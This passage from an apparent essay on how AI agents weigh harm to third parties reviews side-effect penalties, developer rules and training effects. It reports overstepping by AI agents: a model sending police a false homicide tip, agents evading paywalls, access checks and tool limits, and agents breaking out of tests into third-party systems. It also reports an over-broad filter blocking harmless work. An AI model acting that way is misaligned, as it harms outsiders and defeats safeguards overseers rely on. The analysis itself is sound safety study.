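which means that w must be below 0.625. An agent that counts everyone's time equally should leave the folder alone, and one that counts a stranger's time at half the user's should delete it. A hospital or a platform at least sets a threshold that somebody could look up. An agent works out its own steps as it goes, and its developers may never have decided what a stranger's time is worth.

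### An objective that names only the task

Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrated the underlying problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. A vase stands on the shortest route. The reward depends only on where the box ends up, so knocking over the vase doesn't reduce it, and going around the vase would take longer.

An objective that includes only the task gives everything else a weight of zero. In the shared-drive example, w = 0, so under this objective even an agent with no hostility towards the stranger should delete the folder to save the user one second.

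A designer can penalize an agent for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything it might damage. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for the real goal of avoiding harm to other people. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to avoid it. Yet two of the best-known penalties measure change or lost options regardless of who is affected.

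### Three formulas for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach. The penalty for an action is

(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s₀, s) − R(s₁, s), 0)

where the sum runs over all possible states s, and |S| is the number of them. The state s₁ follows the agent's action, and s₀ is what would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The agent then maximises its task reward minus the penalty times a chosen constant.

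A world with only two files, each of which either exists or doesn't, has four possible states. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it permanently deletes the first file, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The penalty for deleting the second file instead is also 0.5, even if the first is a cached web page and the second is a stranger's thesis.

Comparing an agent's effects with what would happen if it did nothing, rather than with the starting state, matters to third parties. In one of the test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent penalized for any irreversible departure from the starting state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Comparing each action with inaction removes that reason, since the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

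Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looks at goals instead of states. The agent receives a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task, and its reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − (λ / scale) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here R is the task reward, Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i from then on, and λ sets how heavily side effects are penalized. The scale keeps the penalty comparable between situations. The auxiliary goals can be random, because an agent that breaks things usually changes its ability to do many other things. In a follow-up, Turner and colleagues used a single randomly generated auxiliary goal to reduce side effects in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life.

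This method also cannot represent who bears the loss. Each Qᵢ measures what the *agent* could achieve, and a stranger's lost thesis may make no difference to that. The formula also penalises increases in the agent's abilities, which helps stop the agent from accumulating power but can discourage it from repairing something a stranger needs. A designer could choose goals that resemble the stranger's, but would then need to know what the stranger wants, and the method's main attraction is that it doesn't require this.

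Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) put other people into the objective directly in *Be Considerate*. In simplified form, the agent maximises

α₀ × (task reward) + Σ αᵢ × E[Vᵢ(s′)]

where s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, and Vᵢ(s′) is how well person i can expect to do from there. The E is an average over the agent's uncertainty about what that person wants. Each α is a weight. In one variant, the agent receives no credit for leaving a person better off than at the start, so it has a reason to avoid harming people but none to interfere on their behalf.

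This formula reproduces the calculation for the shared folder when the user has a weight of 1 and the stranger has a weight of w. It is the only one of the three that can represent whose loss it is. A designer could also set a bystander's weight above the user's, much as Kauppinen would have a car put more of the risk on its passenger. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the agent has to know who the other people are and roughly what they want, since it has no V for a folder's owner if it cannot tell who the owner is.

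The published tests of these methods used gridworlds (simple worlds made of squares) and similar games. No major developer is publicly known to have trained a language-model agent with any of the three formulas. Using relative reachability in an office network would require a list of the states the network could be in, and attainable utility preservation would require a reliable estimate of what the agent could do after each possible step.

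The simpler idea that agents should take more care with steps they cannot undo has carried over better from this research. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a system called SABER, which lets the agent read freely but runs a check before any step that changes something. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists destructive side effects and unconfirmed irreversible actions among the risks that safety benchmarks cover. It cites an early test, ToolEmu, in which even the safest agent made tool-related errors in 23.9% of cases. That figure comes from models now several generations old, and it includes errors that hurt the user as well as those that hurt outsiders.

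### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Today's agents implicitly weigh their user's goals against harm to third parties. How they do so depends on their training, including whose feedback the developer uses, and on written rules. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI regularly revises its equivalent, the Model Spec, and the version compared here is from December 2025.

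Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes Claude's principals, the people whose instructions it follows, from everyone else. Claude works for its principals but should still treat other people with decency and care. Anthropic compares Claude to an exemplary professional, who stays within the scope of the job and does not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. When an action might do harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe, and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether those who bear the risk have consented to it.

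OpenAI's Model Spec has more operational rules for side effects. An agent should work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the people instructing it, which can include which side effects are acceptable. The agent should minimize unintended effects, get approval for significant ones, especially if they are hard to reverse, and report honestly on what happened. It should prefer reversible methods, such as moving files to the trash instead of erasing them.

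Anthropic and OpenAI give similar advice about when a model should stop to ask. Anthropic says that waiting for a person can make a long task much slower, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. Pausing is most likely to be worth the delay when Claude is about to take a destructive action. OpenAI likewise wants its models to weigh the drawbacks of interrupting the user against those of guessing wrong.

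Neither document gives a number for w. Anthropic comes closer to recognising the stranger's position because it makes the consent of those at risk a separate consideration. OpenAI's rule about reversible methods is easier to apply and check, and would probably protect the folder more reliably. A rule that required agents both to consider consent and to follow OpenAI's rule on reversible methods would be better than either requirement alone.

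Companies that deploy agents also have their own reasons to limit damage, but mainly damage to themselves. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that safety tests have neglected harm to the organisation that deploys an agent. They define owner-harm as an action that leaves the owner's utility lower than before:

U(after) < U(before)

The definition specifies whose loss counts, unlike the first two side-effect formulas. But deleting the shared folder would usually pass this test, because the user who deployed the agent saves 30 minutes and someone else bears the loss. A company could therefore make its agents much safer for paying customers without making them any safer for third parties.

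### Asking the user does not obtain the stranger's consent

The most common safeguard in practice is for the agent to ask the user before acting. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe how hard it is to decide how much an assistant should find out first. Asking questions helps it avoid serious mistakes, but asking too many makes it inconvenient to use. In their example, a lawyer tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, intending it only for the in-house team, and the assistant sends it to people outside the team. Asking the lawyer who should receive the brief would have prevented this.

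Asking works there because the lawyer knows the answer and has the authority to give it. A user asked about a stranger's folder may lack both the knowledge and the authority. The table compares five options for the agent, in minutes of net benefit, for three values of w. In the table, the user knows no more about the folder than the agent does and takes a minute to approve the deletion. Contacting the folder's owner takes the user five minutes and always produces the right answer. Moving the folder to a bin that empties after a month, and telling the owner, cuts the chance of permanent loss from 2% to 0.5%.

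| What the agent does | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder | 30 | 6 | −18 |
| Asks the user, who agrees, then deletes it | 29 | 5 | −19 |
| Moves it to the bin and tells the owner | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Asks the owner first | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking the user makes the result slightly worse in every column. The user's approval permits the agent to act on their behalf and may settle who is responsible for any loss, but the stranger's risk stays at 2%. The user, who gains the 30 minutes, cannot consent to that risk for the stranger, just as a passenger cannot consent to a risk for a cyclist.

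Asking the owner is better than deleting outright if the stranger's time counts for more than about 12% of the user's. People who disagree widely about this weight can therefore agree on what the agent should do. The exact weight matters only when every option puts somebody at serious risk, and with a little effort the agent can often find an option that doesn't.

An agent cannot always ask the person at risk. The owner may have left the organisation, or a thousand people may each face a tiny risk from the same change. The owner might also refuse for a bad reason, such as dislike of the user. The agent can then ask someone whose job is to represent everyone affected, such as the administrator of the shared drive. That person's approval carries more weight than the user's, because the user stands to gain, but it is not the same as the owner's consent.

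Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant confirmation requests lead people to approve without reading, so an agent should save them for steps that are consequential and hard to undo, or that affect someone other than the user. A question such as "shall I proceed?" is too vague to help. Before the agent cancels a booking, the user needs to see which travellers would lose their seats and whether they could get them back.

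An instruction to ask for approval can disappear during a task. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the software around it often replaces earlier parts with a summary. Li and colleagues describe how the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting" and report real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions the user had ruled out. A permission setting outside the model that blocks deletion until somebody approves it does not depend on the model's context.

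### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's own agents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Using link shorteners mainly evaded a limit on Claude itself, but the other three behaviours put the risk on organisations that had no part in the task.

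The best-documented case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

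The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, so the damage was small. With a less effective filter, a detective might have spent hours on it, or a bereaved family might have heard of a new witness. Nobody stood to gain anything comparable, because the task was only an exercise. Giving almost any weight to the interests of the police or the family would have ruled out submitting the tip.

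Anthropic's instructions failed the same way as the reward for moving the box. They listed several harms but left out the one that occurred. A general rule against deceiving third parties would have covered it, and the constitution contains one. But Haiku 4.5 came out about three months before Anthropic published the constitution, so the case is poor evidence of how well training on that document works.

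Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This transfers risk from the user to a third party. If Claude stops, the user is left with an unfinished task, but if it gets past a paywall or an access check, the user gets the result and the website's owner loses the protection that the restriction provided. The constitution says that Claude should report that it can't do a task rather than subvert a safeguard, so Claude fell short of its developer's standard in these cases.

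More serious incidents in 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. Anthropic's partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. A model that thinks no outsiders exist will estimate the chance of harming one at zero, so giving outsiders more weight won't change its decision. The remedy for such cases is to make agents slower to conclude that a situation isn't real, and to build test environments they cannot get out of.

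The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so this rate is not an estimate of how often customers' agents do the same.

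All these cases come from tests or from Anthropic's own use of its models. They show that capable agents sometimes put outsiders at risk to finish a task, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring, and it is changing its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that blocks an action if the model seems to be breaking out of a test environment. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because Haiku was using a form that anyone could fill in, on a page it had permission to visit.

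### Telling people what an agent did to them

The Philadelphia police first heard about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay "unacceptable". They could not have identified it themselves because it read like any other tip. Even a developer with complete records can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for security tests that had gone wrong and missed a break-in from January 2026, which it did not find until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If an outside company had noticed the January break-in, it would have had no such records to search.

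Shi and DiFranzo examined how often public descriptions of agents address this problem. They read 63 documents published since 2020 (46 research papers and 17 technical guides, governance frameworks and similar sources) and recorded which safeguards each one clearly described.

| What the document clearly describes | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can use | 40 |
| A record of what the agent does | 37 |
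| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause before consequential steps | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Nearly half of the documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect outsiders, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an agent's action. That document made a general proposal for AI systems that people can contest and did not describe a working agent. Another 28 mentioned a possible channel for complaints, such as a feedback form, but did not explain who would review a complaint or what the reviewer could do about it. Most of the documents also did not describe any notice to the people affected.

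These counts come from documents, so they may miss safeguards that a product's maker has not published. One person did the main coding of the documents, and the sample favoured technically detailed ones. Research papers also have little reason to discuss complaints procedures. Still, the difference between 37 and 1 is too large for a few coding errors to explain. Developers have thought much harder about records that help them debug an agent than about what a third party would need after losing a file.

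According to Shi and DiFranzo, an affected person may need only four pieces of information: what the agent did that involved them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to get the action corrected. A short message in place of the missing folder could supply all four. Without that message, the bin in the earlier table would protect almost nobody, because the owner of a folder unopened for a year is unlikely to notice within a month that it has gone. The chance of permanent loss would stay close to 2%, and leaving the folder alone would again be the better choice if both people's time counts equally.

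It is harder to identify who is responsible for an agent when it comes from outside the organisation. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the victim can see what an agent did but not which account it belongs to, while the company that hosts the model can see the account but not what the agent did elsewhere. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something wrong with its test, but nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected.

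Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection quickly:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive piece of text, such as an unusual reference number, where the agent will read it.
3. The agent passes the text to its language model as part of its normal work.
4. The company that hosts the model searches its logs for the text within a narrow period and finds the account.

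The method worked almost perfectly in tests with agents whose owners were not trying to hide. For owners who filter out suspicious text, the researchers use details that the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes the agent less useful. The method suits an agent that keeps sending abusive messages or overloading a website. It helps less against one that deletes a folder and never comes back, unless somebody planted the text in advance, and it doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers.

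Tracing an agent to its user could also identify somebody who used it to criticise a government or contact a journalist. Chocron and colleagues therefore limit requests to authorised bodies with a legitimate reason and have the hosting company record each request. A message left by the agent is less intrusive and is usually enough when the user is honest. Developers should make such messages the default for any action that removes or changes something belonging to another person, and reserve tracing for when there is no message. Liability law then determines whether the user, the developer or the operator has to pay.

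### Should an agent refuse whenever outsiders might be harmed?

A simpler policy would be for agents to refuse any task that might harm a third party. The stranger has not agreed to the risk and gains nothing from it. Refusal also doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If the true chance of destroying the stranger's work is 2% but the agent estimates it at 1%, even an agent that counts both people equally will calculate an expected loss of 24 minutes instead of 48 and delete the folder.

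Nearly everything an agent does might harm somebody. An email might upset its recipient, a software update might break another program, and a booking might take the last table from another customer. Some of these losses are not wrongs, since nobody has a right to the last table. An agent that accepted no risk to outsiders could do almost nothing, like a robot that freezes in a crowd because any movement might cause a collision.

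Refusal also moves harm to other people. The user loses the 30 minutes, and the drive stays full, which may stop colleagues from saving their own work. These other third parties can easily have more at stake than the person refusal protects. Suppose an agent could repair a security flaw in a program that 500 people use. The repair has a 1% chance of breaking a stranger's software, which would take 10 hours to fix, so the expected loss is 6 minutes. If the flaw remains, each of the 500 people has a 0.1% chance of losing 20 hours of work to an attacker, so their combined expected loss is 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A rule of refusing would spare the stranger an expected loss of 6 minutes and leave the program's users with one 100 times as large.

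Someone who sees a moral difference between doing and allowing harm will answer that the agent would be responsible for the broken software but not for the attack. That is a reason to give extra weight to harm the agent causes. But refusing here would be justified only if that harm counted more than 100 times as much as harm the agent allows, and few people would hold a careful human engineer to that standard.

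Blunt safety rules can also block harmless requests. Zhang and Jiang tested a safety filter on scenarios in which an agent might harm its owner. The filter raised no false alarms on harmless requests in most categories, but one overly broad rule blocked 20% of those about computer infrastructure. Zhang and Jiang built the scenarios themselves after tuning the filter, so its overall error rate may be higher in practice. Users who run into such refusals may turn the filter off or switch to a less careful agent, and then third parties lose the protection too.

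Under the same assumptions, an agent that deletes a thousand folders like the one on the shared drive saves its users 500 hours but destroys about 800 hours of work belonging to 20 strangers. An agent that always refuses destroys no work but saves no time, while one that always asks the owners also destroys no work and saves about 407 hours. Refusal is the safest policy only if the agent has no better way to protect the strangers.

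The case for caution is stronger than these totals imply. If the chance of loss were 1%, deleting all thousand folders would save users 500 hours and destroy 400 hours of other people's work, so an agent that minimised total harm would go ahead. Ten people would each lose a week's work so that a thousand users could each save half an hour. On the view that Kauppinen adapts from Voorhoeve, benefits this small may not count at all against a loss so much larger. An agent should therefore compare totals but also limit the risk it imposes on any one outsider, at least when each user gains little.

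An agent should refuse some acts outright. Gabriel and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user. That would rule out breaking into a third party's server, however useful the data on it. The law is only a minimum, because a user with the right permissions can often lawfully delete a folder that a stranger depends on. When an act is legal but could harm others, the agent should first look for a reversible method and tell the people affected. If the harm would be serious and irreversible, the agent should ask them or their representative, and stop if it can't reach anyone and the benefit of going ahead is small.

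## How training sets a distribution that nobody wrote down

When an agent deletes a stranger's folder, its decision reflects some weight on the stranger's time, even if its developers never discussed one. The weight comes from training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on whatever the developers measure. This is how the American hospital algorithm learned, from records of what care had cost, to give Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Developers can steer the result by penalising harm or by penalising some errors more than others. They may still get a different distribution of risk from the one they wanted, and people who are missing from the data or the scoring may get little protection.

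### Penalising the worse error

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, trained a language model to triage children at a Korean hospital. They had records of 74,170 visits, each with a nurse's rating from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). The model gave four answers to each training case, and the training method made the better-rewarded answers more likely. The reward worked as follows:

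- An exact match with the nurse's level earned the most.
- Under-triage lost more than over-triage.
- Rating a level 1 or 2 child as level 4 or 5 brought an extra penalty.
- Over-triage lost only a little, enough to discourage the model from rating every child as urgent.

The table compares the result with that of XGBoost, a conventional statistical model that used vital signs and other structured data but not the nurses' written notes. Both models rated the same 14,832 visits.

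| Outcome | Language model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1–2 children rated level 4–5 | 97 | 143 |
| Level 1–3 children rated level 4–5 | 1,128 | 1,542 |
| Level 4–5 children rated level 1–3 | 2,415 | 1,233 |
| All over-triage | 3,942 (26.6%) | 2,157 (14.5%) |
| Level 1 children rated level 1 | 38.2% | 52.2% |
| All ratings correct | 58.6% | 69.4% |

The language model made about a third fewer of the most hazardous misses (97 against 143) but over-triaged 1,785 more children. At the boundary between levels 3 and 4, it missed 414 fewer urgent children but wrongly rated 1,182 more non-urgent children as urgent, nearly three for each miss avoided. If a hospital ordered its queue by these ratings, sicker children would wait behind some of the children wrongly rated as urgent.

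The reward should produce this pattern, but the comparison cannot show how much of it the reward caused, because XGBoost is a different kind of model with different inputs. A better test would train the same language model twice, once with this reward and once with equal penalties for both errors.

The improvement did not extend to the sickest children. Each model rated 4 of the 251 level 1 children as level 4 or 5, and the language model correctly identified only 96 of the 251, compared with 131 for XGBoost. It put most of the others at level 2 or 3, where they might wait longer than they safely could. Lee and colleagues note that established triage systems often identify 70–80% or more of highly urgent children, and conclude that their model should not work without human oversight.

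A penalty on average error can fail to protect the worst-off because there are so few of them. Level 1 children made up 1.7% of the visits. Suppose a change to the model would correct 10 misses among level 2 children but cause 5 new ones at level 1. If every miss carries the same penalty, the change raises the average reward, so training favours it. To prevent this, the penalty for a level 1 miss would have to be more than twice that for a level 2 miss. The extra penalty in the Korean reward covered levels 1 and 2 together, and it did not apply when the model rated a level 1 child as level 3.

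A heavier penalty also helps only if the model can recognise the case. In one of the four worst misses, the patient's notes contained the abbreviation "DI", which the model read as diarrhoea instead of drug ingestion. Lee and colleagues also tried a second, longer training run that gave the rare levels more weight in the data. Accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the model recognised only 27.6% of level 4 children. Because both the length and the weighting changed, it is unclear which made the results worse.

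A hospital that wants to protect the sickest children should set a minimum share of level 1 cases that a model must catch, and reject any model that falls short, however good its average is.

### Ethical costs in a learned driver

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, made a closer comparison by training the same driving agent with different penalties. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Their agent earned reward for steady progress and 25 points for arriving. It lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. Even this ordinary driving reward divides risk, since it penalises hitting a pedestrian one and a half times as much as hitting a car, and no more than driving off the road.

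The ethical version also had a cost made of the Munich planner's total-risk, equality and worst-off terms, with equal weights. The selfish version's cost counted only the car's own risk. In both cases, training looked for behaviour that would

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ η

where E is an average over many drives and η is a limit that the designers choose. The method turns this into a single objective, reward − λ × (cost − η), and raises λ while the cost is above the limit. The designers therefore choose how much risk is acceptable, but training finds λ, the rate at which the agent gives up progress for safety.

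Li and Okhrin trained the agents on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded in American cities and tested them on 75 others. The standard version in the table had no ethical or selfish cost. The other two had the strictest limit, 0.6. The figures after the ± sign show the spread.

| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
| Selfish | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
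| Ethical | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |

The ethical version did best for everyone, but the selfish version achieved about nine tenths of the reduction in other people's risk, much as in the Munich simulations. The remaining difference is small compared with the spread. The two costs are also on different scales, so a limit of 0.6 may be stricter for one version than for the other. The results pool everyone outside the car, so they do not show whether cyclists gained as much as other drivers.

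Changing other parts of the agent reversed the result. Without the network's memory of earlier moments, the ethical version put more risk on others than the selfish one did (0.213 against 0.158). The same happened, by a smaller margin, when training no longer replayed rare dangerous moments more often than ordinary ones (0.165 against 0.154). These spreads overlap too, but the ethical terms and their weights were the same throughout, so an engineer who simplifies the network to save computing power could undo the protection without changing them.

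That could not happen so easily in the Munich planner, which applies the weights while the car is driving. An engineer can raise the equality weight and immediately see which path the planner selects. Li and Okhrin's agent used the weights only during training. On the road, its network turns the positions and speeds of nearby road users into a target position and speed, without calculating anyone's risk. An engineer who changes a weight has to retrain the agent and can learn the effect only by testing it.

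The cost limit also applies to an average across drives, whereas the Munich planner's cap applies to each manoeuvre. If nine drives have a cost of 0.5 and a tenth has a cost of 1.5, the average is 0.6, so an agent could meet the limit while putting a cyclist in serious danger on the tenth drive.

Learned behaviour also has an advantage. Training takes the consequences of later steps into account, so an agent can learn to avoid risky situations before any single decision looks dangerous. In one scene, the full ethical agent stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic, while the standard version and the two ethical versions with parts removed tried to overtake. A developer could combine the two methods by having a learned agent propose a path and a separate check reject any path that puts one person at too much risk.

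### People whom a detector misses

Li and Okhrin assumed that the car always has everyone's location. A real car relies on detectors trained on labelled images to recognise people, and these detectors may recognise some people better than others.

In 2023, researchers in London and Beijing reported that eight detectors missed children and darker-skinned pedestrians more often than other people. King's College London publicised the finding in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, and news outlets still repeat it. But the skin-tone result disappeared from the final version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* (May 2026) traces the change. The first version put the average miss rate at 31.05% for light-skinned people and 38.58% for dark-skinned people. The final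 version puts the rates at 30.15% and 29.71%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Other tests suggest that a gap existed in older detectors and has since narrowed. *FACET* (2023) found that an older detector was worst at finding people with the darkest skin. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) checked a newer one, YOLO11, and found no systematic difference by race or gender. Both studies used general photographs, so they are only indirect evidence of how detectors perform on roads.

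The age gap remained in the final version of the 2023 study. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and at night they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. All eight did worse on children, as did the detectors tested in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019). A likely reason is that children are smaller and take up less of the image. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found the same pattern in a simulator, where small bodies were hard to detect but skin tone and gender made little difference.

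A better detector does not necessarily close this gap. PRNet, one of the weakest of the eight, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. Faster R-CNN, one of the strongest, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the adult rate.

Suppose a planner weighs harm to everyone equally and removes 90% of the collision risk for each person the car detects, but none for anyone it misses. With Faster R-CNN's miss rates, an adult would keep 0.052 + 0.948 × 0.1, or about 15%, of the original risk. A child would keep 0.261 + 0.739 × 0.1, or about 33%. Driving more slowly past parked vans and schools would protect people whether or not the car detects them, while giving more weight to harm to children would not help the children it misses.

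The example exaggerates the problem for a modern robotaxi. These miss rates come from single images, while a car gets many views of the same person. The Argument also points out that Waymo's cars use lidar and radar, which measure shape and distance and are unaffected by skin colour, though children are still smaller and so harder to detect. It adds that human drivers also find children harder to see, so the fair comparison is between a robotaxi and the driver it replaces. Even a fleet that does better than human drivers could leave children with more of the remaining risk than adults.

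### Exchange rates between lives

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may absorb its attitudes about whose life matters. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these attitudes by asking models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

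They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

fits the answers as closely as possible. Φ turns the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the two averages are equal. For outcomes of the form "N lives saved in country X", they fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b

with separate values of a and b for each country. Because ln 1 = 0, one Japanese life has a utility equal to Japan's b. In simplified form, the number of American lives with the same utility is

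N = e^((b for Japan − b for the US) / a for the US)

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the answer was roughly ten. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended this. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it came from the training text, because larger models from different companies have similar preferences, but they did not test that explanation.

The ratio is easy to overinterpret because it depends on a as well as on the difference between the two b values. If that difference is 1, one Japanese life equals 2.7 American lives when a is 1, and 7.4 when a is 0.5. A small a means that the model's choices depend little on how many people it would save. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a model that responds to a country's name but gives little weight to the number of people.

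The wording of the question matters too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model consistently rated them as equal. Without the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that forced choices also hide indifference on questions that are not specifically about lives. When 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", between 48.2% and 100% of each model's stated preferences were neutral.

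These results undermine the ten-to-one figure, since a model that valued one life as much as ten others should not rate the lives equal when that option is available. The ranking may still reflect a slight leaning, which would produce a consistent order in forced choices, whereas a model with no leaning would split them evenly. Slight leanings matter when a system has to choose, for example when it ranks requests for emergency aid and cannot answer "equal".

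Newer models have such leanings as well, but they may not act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The rankings covered policies and the saving of lives from different countries, religions and species, and they predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better.

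This is good evidence that forced choices do not measure a general motive. It is weaker evidence about safety, because writing an essay puts nobody at risk. A preference might also affect how a model decides between people even if it never makes the model work harder.

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision that does affect someone's safety, whether a car should stop for a pedestrian who is about to cross. Language models made this decision for 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes, with one personal detail about the pedestrian added at a time. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop 92% of the time when gender wasn't mentioned, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman, and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 chose to stop for only 95% of paralysed pedestrians, but for at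 least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. GPT-4o nearly always chose to stop, and its rates differed by about half a percentage point between descriptions.

Only the added detail changed, so differences between scenes are unlikely to explain these results. But the models other than GPT-4o had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o is two years old, and all of them read text instead of driving. The study shows that a general-purpose model can break the European rule against weighing people by personal characteristics without anyone programming it to, but it does not show that any robotaxi in service behaves this way.

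On average, the models stopped more often when the description left out personal details, so a developer could remove those details before the model decides. The car would still need to know that someone is crossing slowly, because that affects the risk regardless of who the person is.

### Whose feedback counts

Developers usually refine a language model by having people compare its answers. Paid raters or users pick the better of two, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A common formula is

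P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards it assigns to the two answers. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely.

Suppose one agent deletes an old folder on a shared drive, while another first spends some of the user's time contacting the folder's owner, a stranger to the user. If the raters see only the freed space and the user's time, and not what the owner might lose, they will tend to prefer deletion, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. The agent could end up giving the owner's time no weight, although no rater or developer decided that it should.

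Part of this follows from the method, because people who base a reward only on what they can see cannot account for a loss they never learn about. The other training methods in this section have the same limit. The Korean triage reward scored each child separately, with no term for the children who would wait longer. Those who waited counted only through the small penalty for over-triage, meant to stop the model from rating every child as urgent. Pedestrians counted in Li and Okhrin's driving reward because the designers included them.

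Developers can also account for outsiders when training a language model, through instructions to raters or written rules such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Zhou and Ackerman found a sign that this works. When winning the competition would fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no sponsor. They had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. However, the prompt named these blatant harms, whereas nothing marks a stranger's folder as different from any other.

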